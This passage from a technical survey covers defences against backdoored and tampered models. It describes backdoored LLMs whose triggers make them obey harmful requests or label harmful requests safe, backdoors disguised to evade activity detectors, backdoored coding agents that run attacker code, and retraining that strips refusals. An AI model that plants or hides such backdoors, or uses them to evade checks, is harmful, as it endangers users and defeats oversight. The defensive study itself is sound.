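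The models have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their backdoors make them obey harmful requests, classify harmful requests as safe, or write negatively about either everything or one person. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase about the year, references to Joe Biden and a style of slang. The trigger for the attack on one person is any discussion of that person. Most models had 10% of their fine-tuning data poisoned, and others had 1% or 5%.

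The most successful method was a simple look-up. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a set of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17.

These figures overstate what a real tester could do, because the trigger was already on the list and the look-up inserted each candidate where the model had learned to expect it. The result shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it. The method also becomes impractical for phrases. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts already takes 3.6 million answers, and those tokens form 576 million ordered pairs.

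Even when the look-up ranked the trigger first, random tokens sometimes had the same effect. On one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful requests as safe. On a model trained to drop its refusals, the typical random token worked 53% of the time. In another model, so many tokens worked that the trigger ranked 345th. These results make it hard to accept the paper's broader claim that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

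The test sometimes failed because the backdoor itself was weak. For example, the strongest general-negativity backdoor worked only 5% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% on the largest.

Searches that used gradients to choose tokens never recovered a trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings nobody had planted that make a model obey harmful requests.

Hughes and colleagues also looked for a way to distinguish a trigger from a jailbreak. They first measure B, the strength of the model's internal signal for a behaviour such as refusing. They then calculate

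σ₁ = ‖∂²B / ∂Θ∂x‖

which measures how much a change in the input x alters the effect of the weights Θ on that signal. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls when the trigger is present. Discarding candidates that left σ₁ above 80% of its normal value removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper also gives 70% as the cut-off, so testers should calibrate it on models with known backdoors.

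Other signs were harder to use. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10% in some backdoored models. But Hughes and colleagues measured this shift against a clean model trained on the same data, and the tester in their scenario doesn't have a clean model.

Pruning also gave mixed results. Removing half of the models' attention heads cut the success rate of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. For the negativity backdoors, removing 90% of the parts targeted for pruning reduced scores on the knowledge test to chance level, while the attack success rate rose to between 61% and 81%.

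A detector that looks for unusual activity on ordinary prompts may also fail. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to keep that activity close to the original model's. Negativity backdoors still worked about 68% of the time on average, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training broke. Refusal backdoors worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% for ordinary ones, so disguising a backdoor this way can make it less effective.

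### Comparing the two results

| | Microsoft's scanner | ToxScreen's look-up |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester has | Weights | Weights and the behaviour to look for |
| Source of candidates | Text the model reproduces | Random tokens plus the planted trigger |
| Backdoored cases | 47 models | 28 configurations |
| Poisoned share of fine-tuning data | About 50% in the team's own models | Mostly 10% |
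| Result | 41 models flagged | Trigger first in 14, top three in 17 |

The scanner's 87% and the look-up's 50% measure different things, because the scanner succeeds if any string changes the model's behaviour enough, while the look-up has to rank the exact trigger first. ToxScreen's experiments don't include Microsoft's scanner, so these papers don't show how it would perform on the models used there. Hughes and colleagues expect the scanner to have trouble with triggers that vary in position or are spread through a prompt.

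The methods could complement each other, because Microsoft's scanner offers a way to get the short list of candidates that the look-up assumes. A tester could take strings that the model reproduces, rank them by attack success rate and use σ₁ to filter out jailbreaks. This combination would still need testing, especially on models trained on little poisoned data.

Triggers based on meaning are the hardest for both methods, but the backdoor can also respond to inputs the attacker didn't intend. A ToxScreen model with a "Joe Biden" trigger also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success rates of up to 97%. A tester who tried the names of well-known politicians might therefore find the backdoor without guessing the exact name.

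In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that triggers it. They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that produces the action, then compared that change with features they could interpret. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Screening fine-tuning data and tracing bad code

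A company that fine-tunes a model usually has the fine-tuning data, so it can run more tests than someone who only downloads the weights. It can search for unusual strings that recur in unrelated examples, or train a test copy and compare its behaviour with the original model's.

Reading training examples one at a time may not reveal poisoning. *PoisonForge* (2026) studies poisoned examples that make a model mention an attacker's chosen entity, such as a country, in one kind of task. It covers 12 open-weight models, mostly with 1% of the data poisoned. Any single example might look like a reasonable answer, so it may be more useful to count how often each name appears in each kind of task. Counting names still wouldn't catch traits that one model can pass to another through harmless-looking data.

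CodeTracer starts after something has gone wrong. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) introduces it as a way to find the fine-tuning examples that taught a code-completion model to write insecure code. The investigator needs the fine-tuning data, the prompt and the bad completion, but no records from the training run. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes three stages:

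1. A language model summarises what makes the code unsafe, leaving out details such as variable names.
2. A search program finds the 500 training files whose logic is most similar.
3. The language model compares each file with the summary and decides whether it contains the same unsafe pattern.

The tests of CodeTracer used more than a million Python files from GitHub and three kinds of security fault, including code that turns off certificate checks. CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the planted examples, and removing the files it identified cut the attack success rate to nearly zero. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost roughly a third of a dollar. Attackers who added filler code or misleading comments raised the miss rate only to a few percent.

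Help Net Security points out that the three faults are also common in harmless code. A low false-positive rate therefore means little unless the clean test files included enough harmless code with these faults. Because of the 500-file limit, one search can't find every example in a larger attack. CodeTracer also can't help until someone notices a bad completion, which may be long after the model is deployed.

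### Adapters and coding agents

Many developers share a small add-on file instead of a complete fine-tuned model. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

W′ = W + UV

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner size of 8, the adapter's matrices U and V together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. An adapter that small can still carry a backdoor, so checking only the base model isn't enough.

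In the fixed-output tests, Microsoft's scanner found 20 of 24 backdoors in models trained with LoRA or a compressed version of it, and 16 of 17 in models whose weights were all retrained. The scanner may work less well on models trained with LoRA, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes the security company's two-stage check for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. This is a vendor's account of its own method, so a buyer should ask for the check's error rates on adapters that somebody else poisoned. Testers of adapters have one advantage over the auditor in ToxScreen because they can run the same prompts with the adapter on and off. If they trust the base model, any large difference must come from the adapter.

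Backdoors are more dangerous in coding agents because these agents act on what they write. In the Microsoft report *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. A test that checks only the agent's replies could miss this. The tester should run the agent on an isolated machine, with and without each suspected trigger, and compare the commands it runs, the files it changes and the network connections it opens. The tester should also put suspected triggers in the files and web pages the agent reads, since an attacker may not control the user's prompt.

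Screening only the data used to turn a model into an agent can also miss a backdoor. In Zhang's experiment, that data was clean and the backdoor came from pretraining.

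## How can unwanted changes to a model's weights be detected?

In the attacks on language models above, the harmful weights came out of training itself. An attacker can also change weights that already exist, or interfere with the updates that produce them. This can happen in four ways:

- Someone alters a saved file before another program loads it.
- A participant in federated or distributed training sends malicious updates.
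- Bits flip in the memory of a computer that is running the model.
- Someone retrains a released model, for example to remove its safeguards.

The comparison a defender can make depends on the case. A saved file should match the original exactly. A server in federated training has no correct update to check against, so it can only compare participants' updates with each other. If bits flip in memory, the copy there will differ from the file on disk. A developer who publishes weights may never see the retrained copies, but can test before release how easily others could retrain the model.

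### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. A developer can record a checkpoint's hash when saving it and compute the hash again before loading, and if the two differ, the file has changed.

An attacker who can replace a model on a download page can often replace the hash printed beside it too. A digital signature prevents this because only the holder of a private key can produce it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group for the security of free software. It works as follows:

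1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens).
2. It puts the hashes in a list.
3. It signs the whole list with the private key and saves the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files untouched.
4. The recipient's program checks the signature with the matching public key.
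5. It hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the list.

Because the signature covers the whole list, an attacker can't combine the weights from one signed version with the tokenizer from another.

Private keys can leak, and many developers would rather not manage them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative in which the training program proves its identity online and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, where a company can look for models signed in its name without permission. The recipient has to state whose signature they expect, because otherwise an attacker could alter the model, sign it under their own name and still pass the check.

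Google, which helped develop the signing software, recommends checking the signature when someone uploads a model, chooses it for deployment or starts training it further. A developer can also sign each checkpoint during a single training run and check the signature before training resumes. NVIDIA signs each version of its models in this format. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that worked on the format, Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting it too.

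A valid signature shows that the weights are the ones the signer signed, but not that they were sound when signed. If Gu and colleagues had signed their road-sign network, the yellow-square backdoor would have passed every signature check. Google's guarantee likewise assumes that nobody has compromised the computers used for training. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, treats a signature as a way to tie a claim to its author. Recipients decide whom to trust, and can withdraw that trust if a claim proves false.

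Legitimate changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, compression or conversion to another format, also produce hashes that don't match the signed ones. Whoever makes the change has to sign the result again.

### Files that run code when loaded

Some model files can do harm when they are loaded, before anyone uses the model. PyTorch has traditionally saved weights with pickle, a Python format that can hold both data and instructions that run during loading. An attacker can add harmful instructions without changing the weights, so the model still works normally. The flaw in ART's Kubeflow component exposes testers to files like this.

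The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the weights and details such as their names and shapes. *mlsec*, a free security toolkit (version 2.0.0, March 2026), can convert checkpoints to it. The converter has to read the old file, so it should run on an isolated machine. Some models also come with separate Python files that may run when the model is loaded, whatever format the weights are in.

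A file scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and looks for dangerous ones, such as a command that starts another program. A scanner that relies on a list of known dangerous functions can miss any that aren't listed. Allowing only the few functions needed to rebuild the weights is safer, but it blocks some harmless files. Signed models need scanning too, because the signer may have included harmful code, knowingly or not. A clean scan is no evidence against a backdoor in the weights. Detecting one requires the trigger searches and weight statistics described earlier.

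### Tracing where a model came from

A downloaded model may have no signature, or its publisher may give a false account of its origin. Cisco has released a free tool, Model Provenance Kit, that estimates whether two transformer models share an origin. It compares their configurations and, if that doesn't settle the matter, five features of the weights:

- how the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) relate to one another;
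- how the sizes of those embeddings vary;
- the values in the normalisation layers, which change little during fine-tuning;
- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer;
- how closely individual weights match in corresponding layers.

The individual weights of independently trained models should barely match, even if the models have the same design. The tool combines the features into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin.

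Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models and reports four errors. All four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4 or rebuilding its vocabulary, so they appear to be related pairs that the tool missed. If so, it found 51 of the 55 related pairs and raised no false alarms. With only 56 unrelated pairs, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 5%. Cisco, which makes the tool, also chose the test pairs. A user who doesn't suspect a particular parent can compare a model with Cisco's database of about 150 base models, but there may be no match if the parent is a rarer model.

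A match identifies the original model, whose weights the tester can then subtract from the copy's. This comparison helped in the TrojAI rounds. The match itself doesn't reveal tampering, because clean and backdoored copies would both match the original.

### Malicious updates during training

In federated learning, the server usually averages the participants' updates. Suppose that four honest participants propose changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 to the same weight, and an attacker proposes 50. The mean is then 10.8. Because the honest values add up to 4, the attacker can make the mean equal any number m by sending 5m − 4. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) point out in *ByzFL* that a single attacker can manipulate an ordinary average arbitrarily.

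The median is 1.0, and in this example it stays there whatever the fifth participant sends. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives about 1.03. The attacker can move it only between about 0.97 and 1.03. If three of the five participants are attackers, they control the median, and two attackers can defeat a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end.

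The trimmed mean protects less well when honest participants disagree. In an example from González and colleagues' code, three honest participants propose 1, 4 and 7 for one value, which average 4. When an attacker sends −4, the ordinary mean falls to 2.0 and the trimmed mean to 2.5, still far from 4. An attacker can also send values within the honest range, which trimming may not remove.

Honest participants often send different updates because their data differ. A carmaker whose cars drive in Sweden will record different road signs from one whose cars drive in the United States, and a server that rejects outliers may discard the Swedish updates. One remedy is to bring the updates closer together before combining them, for instance by averaging each one with its nearest neighbours.

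ByzFL, a free Python library built by González and colleagues, simulates such training and lets the tester choose the number of attackers and how much participants' data differ. It includes the median, the trimmed mean and several more elaborate methods. For each method, it records the highest test accuracy reached under each attack and reports the lowest of these figures. This is the worst case only among the attacks the tester selected, and using the highest accuracy during training can hide a later collapse. In one simulation with ten honest participants, two attackers and very different data, a trimmed mean held up well against one attack but did worse against two others, even with extra steps to bring the updates closer together.

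A good result in ByzFL doesn't show that a real system is safe, since real participants may differ in ways the simulation leaves out. The library's benchmark supports two training algorithms and reports accuracy and loss, so a tester worried about backdoors has to measure the attack success rate separately.

Large models often train on many machines that belong to one organisation. *mlsec* can monitor the gradients from each machine and flag any machine whose gradients differ sharply from the others. It also adds up small deviations over time, so a slow drift can eventually raise an alarm. The project's documentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so a developer would need to plant malicious updates in a test run to find out how well this works.

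### Why one flipped bit can matter

Computers commonly store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The value is

(−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 0.078125, which is 1.25 × 2⁻⁴. Its stored exponent is 123, or 01111011 in binary. Flipping the first of those eight bits adds 128 to the exponent, so the weight becomes 1.25 × 2¹²⁴, or about 2.7 × 10³⁷. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would change the weight by less than 10⁻⁸.

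Quantisation limits the damage from a flipped bit by storing each weight as a small whole number, often with eight bits. Flipping the sign bit of 85, for example, gives −43, which is a large but limited change. Carefully chosen flips can still ruin such a model. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that flipped 13 bits out of 93 million in a quantised image classifier, ResNet-18, and cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

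*mlsec* can scan checkpoints for infinite or very large weights, which should catch a value of 10³⁷. The scan would probably miss the change from 85 to −43, since −43 is an ordinary value. Checking the file's signature won't detect a bit that flips after the file is loaded. An operator can hash the weights in memory at intervals, but the model may give wrong answers between a flip and the next check.

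### Proving that flips are harmless

Zhang and colleagues' tool, BFAVerifier, tests whether a bit flip could do harm, not whether one has happened. It replaces one weight with the range of values that flips could give it, then calculates the range of possible outputs, much as interval bound propagation does for altered inputs. If that range is too wide to settle the question, an exact solver searches for a harmful flip. Each task checks whether flipping up to one, two or four bits in any single parameter could break a required property, such as correct classification, for a particular set of inputs.

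The paper counts a task as "solved" whether the tool proves the network safe or finds a harmful flip. On quantised networks that help drones avoid collisions, the tool solved 147 of 165 tasks, finding a harmful flip in 133 and proving 14 safe. It ran out of time on the other 18. The paper also describes all 2,160 tasks on small digit classifiers as verified free of attacks, but in the one setting it breaks down, 69 of 120 tasks had a harmful flip.

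Results were better for two somewhat larger digit classifiers, with about 110,000 and 130,000 parameters. The tool proved 612 of 720 tasks safe, found a harmful flip in 20 and timed out on 88. These networks are still much smaller than ResNet-18, which has more than 11 million parameters. The tool also considers only one altered parameter at a time. Checking pairs in the same way would be impractical, because the larger classifier has about 8.4 billion pairs of parameters.

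A developer of a small, safety-critical model could use the results to decide which weights need extra protection, but would have to rerun the analysis after any further training.

### Repairing and detecting flips in use

An error-correcting code adds check bits that let a computer find and restore stored bits that have changed. Check bits normally take up extra memory, but in *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) hide them inside the model. Their method finds the layers where random bit flips do the most damage and protects the most significant bits of those layers. It stores the check bits in the least significant bits of less sensitive layers, where small changes hardly matter. It also uses a secret key to spread neighbouring weights across different groups, so an attacker who flips several bits close together is less likely to cause more errors in one group than the code can correct.

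In tests on ten image networks and ten language models with up to 13 billion parameters, SANAI kept accuracy within about one percentage point of normal with up to 12% of the bits flipped. One attack flipped 500 chosen bits in a CIFAR-10 classifier and reduced its accuracy to 10.1%, no better than guessing. The correction restored accuracy to 94.9%. In a hardware design, the checking circuit added 0.41% to the chip area.

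These tests assume that errors occur in the protected layers but not in the layers that hold the check bits, which matters a great deal at high error rates. The stronger of SANAI's two codes can repair up to 12 errors in a group of 48 protected bits and 88 check bits. If 12% of the protected bits flip, the group has about six errors on average. If the check bits flip at the same rate, it has about 16, too many to repair. The 12% figure therefore probably doesn't apply to errors spread evenly across memory. SANAI also alters the low-order bits of the weights, so a developer has to sign the model after adding the check bits.

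BARE-AI monitors how active each layer is while the model runs. It detected bit flips with up to 98% accuracy on image models and 74% to 95% on language models. It could restore image models almost fully but language models only in part. Monitoring slowed the models by about 10%, or about 6% in a lighter setting. Unlike the overhead of an error-correcting code, this overhead doesn't grow with the number of flips the system has to handle.

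The table shows when each method works.

| Method | During training | Before release or loading | While the model is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | At each checkpoint | Yes | Only by hashing the copy in memory |
| File scanning | Before loading a checkpoint from elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Lineage tracing | On a downloaded starting model | Yes | No |
| Median or trimmed mean | At every update | No | No |
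| BFAVerifier | No | Once the weights are final | No |
| SANAI | No | Adds the check bits | Repairs flips |
| BARE-AI | No | Prepares the detector | Detects flips |

### Retraining a released model

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a free toolkit that measures how well a language model's refusals of harmful requests survive nine kinds of tampering. Eight retrain the weights, and two of these use harmless data to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. The ninth changes the model's internal activity while it runs.

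Attack settings matter as much here as they do for evasion attacks, so the toolkit tries 40 combinations for each attack, or 360 runs per model. It scores the retrained model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model complies. It then picks the highest score among the versions that lost no more than 10% of their original result on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the highest score could come from an attack that badly damaged the model. One version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

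All 21 open-weight models failed, with the most effective attack on each producing a score above 0.74. Five of them had defences designed to prevent this. Most of the models had at most 8 billion parameters, but retraining also removed the safeguards of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 0.93. Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals too, but by less.

One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Some defences did better against a weaker attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it made little difference against full-strength retraining. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of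 thousands of retraining steps, while the best result in outside tests is several hundred.

TamperBench measures how easily someone could retrain a model, but it doesn't detect whether a particular copy has been changed. A user who has the original hashes can check that immediately by comparing them with the copy's. If they differ, the user still has to test the copy's refusals, because the hashes don't show what the change did.

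### Can comparing checkpoints separate learning from tampering?

ART has no module for this, and a hash can't help between two checkpoints of a running job, because ordinary training changes the weights and therefore the hash. *mlsec* compares statistical fingerprints instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

In a typical use, pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of a layer's weights that fall in range i in the new and old checkpoints. If half of the weights were positive before and 60% are positive now, D is about 0.02 with natural logarithms. A sudden jump in D is worth investigating, but a change in the data or the learning rate could cause it. A small edit may hardly change D. Changing one weight in a million shifts each share by at most a millionth, and swapping two weights within a layer leaves D unchanged.

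*WIP*, a working draft by Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), studies an edit to face-recognition networks that makes them confuse two people or fail to recognise someone. The attacker changes only the last layer, which an honest developer might also fine-tune. According to the draft, the edit is indistinguishable from fine-tuning, and no earlier hash exists for a newly fine-tuned model.

Their detector therefore examines the network's behaviour rather than its weights. Given two photographs, it estimates how likely they are to show different people, once from a late but unedited layer and once from the last layer. If the estimates are 0.95 and 0.03, the gap of 0.92 suggests that someone has edited the last layer. In tests on 1,000 attacked models, the detector caught over 95% of the affected pairs at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. It needs no clean copy of the model, but it can detect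 an attack only when someone submits an affected pair. An attacker who also edited the earlier layer might remove the gap.

A developer who controls the training run can do a stronger test by repeating the recorded steps from the previous signed checkpoint, with the same code, data order and random seed, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. The two may not match exactly because of rounding differences between processors, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and a very small edit could fall within it. Repeating only a few randomly chosen stretches of the run takes less computation but would miss an edit made elsewhere. The test can expose a change made outside the recorded training but not poisoned data, because repeating the training on the same data would reproduce the backdoor and the checkpoints would agree.

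## How do the tests fit into a training pipeline, and what do they give an auditor?

Each test needs something that exists only from a certain stage of a training run. Suppose a company is training a road-sign classifier with 43 classes on photographs from several suppliers. It could place the tests like this:

| Stage | Tests | What they need | Cost | What should stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
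| Data intake | Hash checks, label counts | The files, their original hashes, the expected class sizes | Minutes, with no training | A hash that doesn't match, or a class that has grown for no known reason |
| First training pass | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | A trained network and its training data | One more training run if the company removes images | Flagged images that look suspicious to a person |
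| Checkpoints | Fast gradient method, PGD | The weights and a few hundred held-out images | A few percent of the training run | Accuracy that holds under the fast gradient method but collapses under PGD |
| Release | AutoAttack, trigger search | The final weights and clean images | Often hours | A recovered trigger that works on this model but not on a clean one, or robust accuracy below the agreed minimum |

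When photographs arrive, the company should record which supplier sent each one, because the provenance defence can't run without that record. AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, also recommends recording the statistical distribution of the inputs and comparing it between training runs. If stop signs rise from 5% of the last data set to 8% of the new one, someone should find out why before training starts. The framework recommends leaving the raw data unchanged where possible and tracking every later processing step, so that investigators can work out whether a bad image came from a supplier or from the company's own software.

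A tool such as aegis-scan can run both detectors after the first training pass. If nobody removes any images afterwards, the company can keep the same network instead of paying for a second training run.

Checkpoint tests need little computation by comparison. If the 500-image PGD check described earlier is run every five epochs during 100 epochs of training, it takes about 200,000 passes through the network, or 4% of the 5 million that ordinary training on 50,000 images needs. The share is smaller with adversarial training, which takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

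At release, the company should test the exact version it will ship. If it compresses the network after testing, the results are for a different model. The company should sign the weights only after the tests are finished, and send the model back for review after any later change. AI Verify likewise treats new training data as needing its own checks.

It helps to write the stopping rules before the run starts, because a team with a deadline can find a harmless explanation for almost any odd result.

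### Armory's repeatable set-up

Armory is a testbed that runs a whole evaluation from one configuration file that specifies the attack, the defence and their settings. It runs each evaluation in a container, which packages the software it needs, so a second tester can run the same file under the same conditions. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* recommends Armory to researchers who need repeatable tests of defences. Two Six Technologies, a US company, developed it with DARPA funding, and its attacks and defences build on those in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART).

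Armory's *Poisoning* (2022) describes four main attacks:

- The dirty-label backdoor puts a trigger on images from one class and gives them the target class's label, as Gu and colleagues did with stop signs.
- The clean-label backdoor puts the trigger on images that already belong to the target class, and slightly weakens their natural features so that the network relies more on the trigger.
- Witches' Brew uses no trigger. It alters correctly labelled training images to make the model misclassify particular images.
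- Sleeper Agent makes faint changes to correctly labelled images, and the attacker shows the trigger only when the model is in use.

There are also four attacks on object detectors, and a speech version of the dirty-label backdoor that uses a whistle or a clap as its trigger.

After training a model on the poisoned data, Armory reports four figures. The first two are accuracy on clean test images for all classes and for the source class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The third is accuracy on the whole test set when the source-class images carry the trigger. The fourth is the attack success rate on those triggered images. If the defence filters the data, Armory also reports the filter's true and false positives and how many images it removed from each class.

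Testers can replace the defence with a "perfect filter", which uses the list of planted images to remove exactly those images. A real detector wouldn't have this list, but the perfect filter shows the best result that filtering could achieve. If the attack success rate is 2% after perfect filtering and 40% after the detector under test, the gap is due to the planted images that the detector missed. Testers can also switch the poisoning off to see what the defence does to clean data. They have to use the switch because setting the poisoned share to zero sometimes causes an error in ART.

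Testers can still misread a setting in a configuration file. In the dirty-label attack, the poisoned share is a percentage of the source class. If that class is stop signs and they make up 5% of the data, a value of 10% poisons only 0.5% of the whole set. In Witches' Brew, the same setting is a percentage of the whole set, and Armory reduces it if the target class has too few images. Two reports that both give "10% poisoned" could therefore describe very different tests.

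One of Armory's scores also needs checking against the code. It compares how false alarms and clean images are spread across the classes, using

e^KL, where KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of false alarms in class i, and qᵢ is that class's share of the clean data. KL is never negative, so this formula can't give a result below 1. But according to the documentation, the score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical distributions. With ten equal classes and every false alarm in one of them, the formula gives 10. With a minus sign before KL, it would give 0.1, which fits the description, so the documented formula is probably missing that sign.

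### Is Armory still maintained?

The original Armory is no longer maintained. Its deprecation notice, reproduced in the *armory-testbed* entry of Ecosyste.ms' research software index, refers users outside the DARPA programme to a successor called armory-library. According to Ecosyste.ms, the original code last changed on 19 January 2024.

The successor seems nearly dormant. DepScope's *armory-library* lists version 24.6.1, from June 2024, as the latest release, and as of September 2025, the last code change Ecosyste.ms had recorded was from July 2025. Two Six Technologies' *armory-library* gives the example of a PGD attack on a classifier of food photographs and doesn't mention poisoning. A team that wants the poisoning scenarios may therefore have to run the old code.

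According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, Armory's October 2023 release moved to ART 1.16. That version predates the fix to ART's activation-clustering and spectral-signature detectors, so anyone reviving Armory should check which version of ART it installs. It may be easier to reproduce Armory's design (one configuration file, a perfect filter and a run without poison) in current software.

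### Planting known poison

A developer can also test a detector without Armory by planting poison in a copy of the training data, as described earlier. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the `detect_poison` command marks each example as clean or poisoned, but the marks alone don't show how many are right.

The `evaluate_defence` command measures how accurately a defence separates poisoned examples from clean ones, but only if the tester supplies a list called `is_clean`, with a 1 for each clean example and a 0 for each poisoned one. It returns a confusion matrix, a table of correct and incorrect classifications from which testers can calculate how often the defence flags clean examples and how often it misses poisoned ones.

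Many people would expect 1 to mean "poisoned", so it's easy to get the list backwards. If the list is reversed, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would appear to have a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 90%.

The list also covers only the poison that the tester planted. If a supplier had already poisoned some of the images, they would be listed as clean, and any that the detector caught would count as false alarms. Testers should therefore inspect a sample of the false alarms as well as count them.

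Nobody has a list of the poisoned examples in the real training data. An auditor who receives only the output of `detect_poison` can't tell whether 300 flagged images indicate poisoning or are the detector's usual number of false positives. The auditor can estimate the detector's error rates from a test with deliberately planted poison, provided that the test used the same settings on similar data.

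Two precautions make the test safer and more trustworthy:

- One person plants the poison and keeps the list, while another chooses the detector's settings without seeing it. Otherwise it is tempting to adjust the threshold until the detector finds everything.
- The tester records the hashes of the planted files and adds them to the intake check, so that nobody can later train a real model on them by accident.

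Training takes up most of the computing time. Three attacks, each with three amounts of poison and three random seeds, take 27 training runs, and three clean controls bring the total to 30. If each run takes two hours, the full set takes 60 hours. A company that retrains every week could skip the full set unless the model design, the data sources or the detector has changed.

### Why most flagged examples are clean

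Suppose 250 of 1,000,000 training examples are poisoned. The planted test has shown that the detector finds 90% of poisoned examples and flags 1% of clean ones by mistake.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Clean examples | 9,998 | 989,752 | 999,750 |
| All examples | 10,223 | 989,777 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 2% of the flagged examples are poisoned. If a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, checking them all takes 85 hours. For half of the flagged examples to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02%.

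A rule that stops the run whenever the detector flags something would stop every run, because this detector flags about 10,000 examples in a clean set of the same size. Comparing the totals hardly helps, because the poison raises the expected number of flags by 223, while chance alone would typically move the total by about 100 in either direction, even if false alarms were independent. The variation can be much larger in practice, as when Tamang's tool flagged well over a thousand clean images with some random seeds and none with others.

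A second detector can shorten the list to the examples that both detectors flag. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, the list would contain about 203 poisoned examples and 100 clean ones, which a person could check in two and a half hours. However, the shorter list would miss about 47 poisoned examples, and detectors that examine the same activations are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

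Deleting every flagged example is sometimes reasonable, even though nearly all of them are clean. The company would lose 1% of its clean data and leave 25 poisoned examples in place. Whether those 25 can still do harm depends on the attack. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in their language models and 100 didn't, so this kind of deletion might have stopped that attack.

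The losses may not be spread evenly across classes, however. If all the false alarms came from one of 43 equally large classes, that class would lose 43% of its images. Armory reports the number removed from each class, which is worth checking before anyone deletes the flagged examples.

### When a defence affects another risk

A defence that helps a model pass one test can make it do worse on another. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes a free Python library that measures how a defence against one risk affects others, including risks to privacy and fairness.

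Researchers tested whether adversarial training makes a model easier to steal. They trained a copy on the model's answers and measured fidelity, the percentage of inputs on which the copy and the original agree. In the table, ε is the limit on how much each input is changed during adversarial training.

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training, ε = 0.01 | Adversarial training, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
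| Census records | 99.1 | 95.3 | 98.3 |
| Clothing images | 92.9 | 92.4 | 96.2 |
| Faces | 94.6 | 87.9 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5 | 83.9 | 86.8 |

Fidelity was higher at the largest ε than at the smallest on all four data sets, and Waheed and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "may" make theft easier. The evidence is weaker than it looks because they didn't measure theft from an undefended model in this experiment. The "no defence" column comes from another experiment in the same paper and allows only a rough comparison. In that comparison, even the strongest adversarial training clearly raised fidelity only for clothing and faces. The face model's accuracy had also fallen to 66%, and it may have been giving nearly everyone the same answer, which would make it very easy to copy.

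Adversarial training had no clear effect on attribute inference, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to guess a hidden trait such as race. On the census data, the attacker's accuracy for race rose from 58.6% to 60.6%, but Waheed and colleagues treat changes under five points as normal variation.

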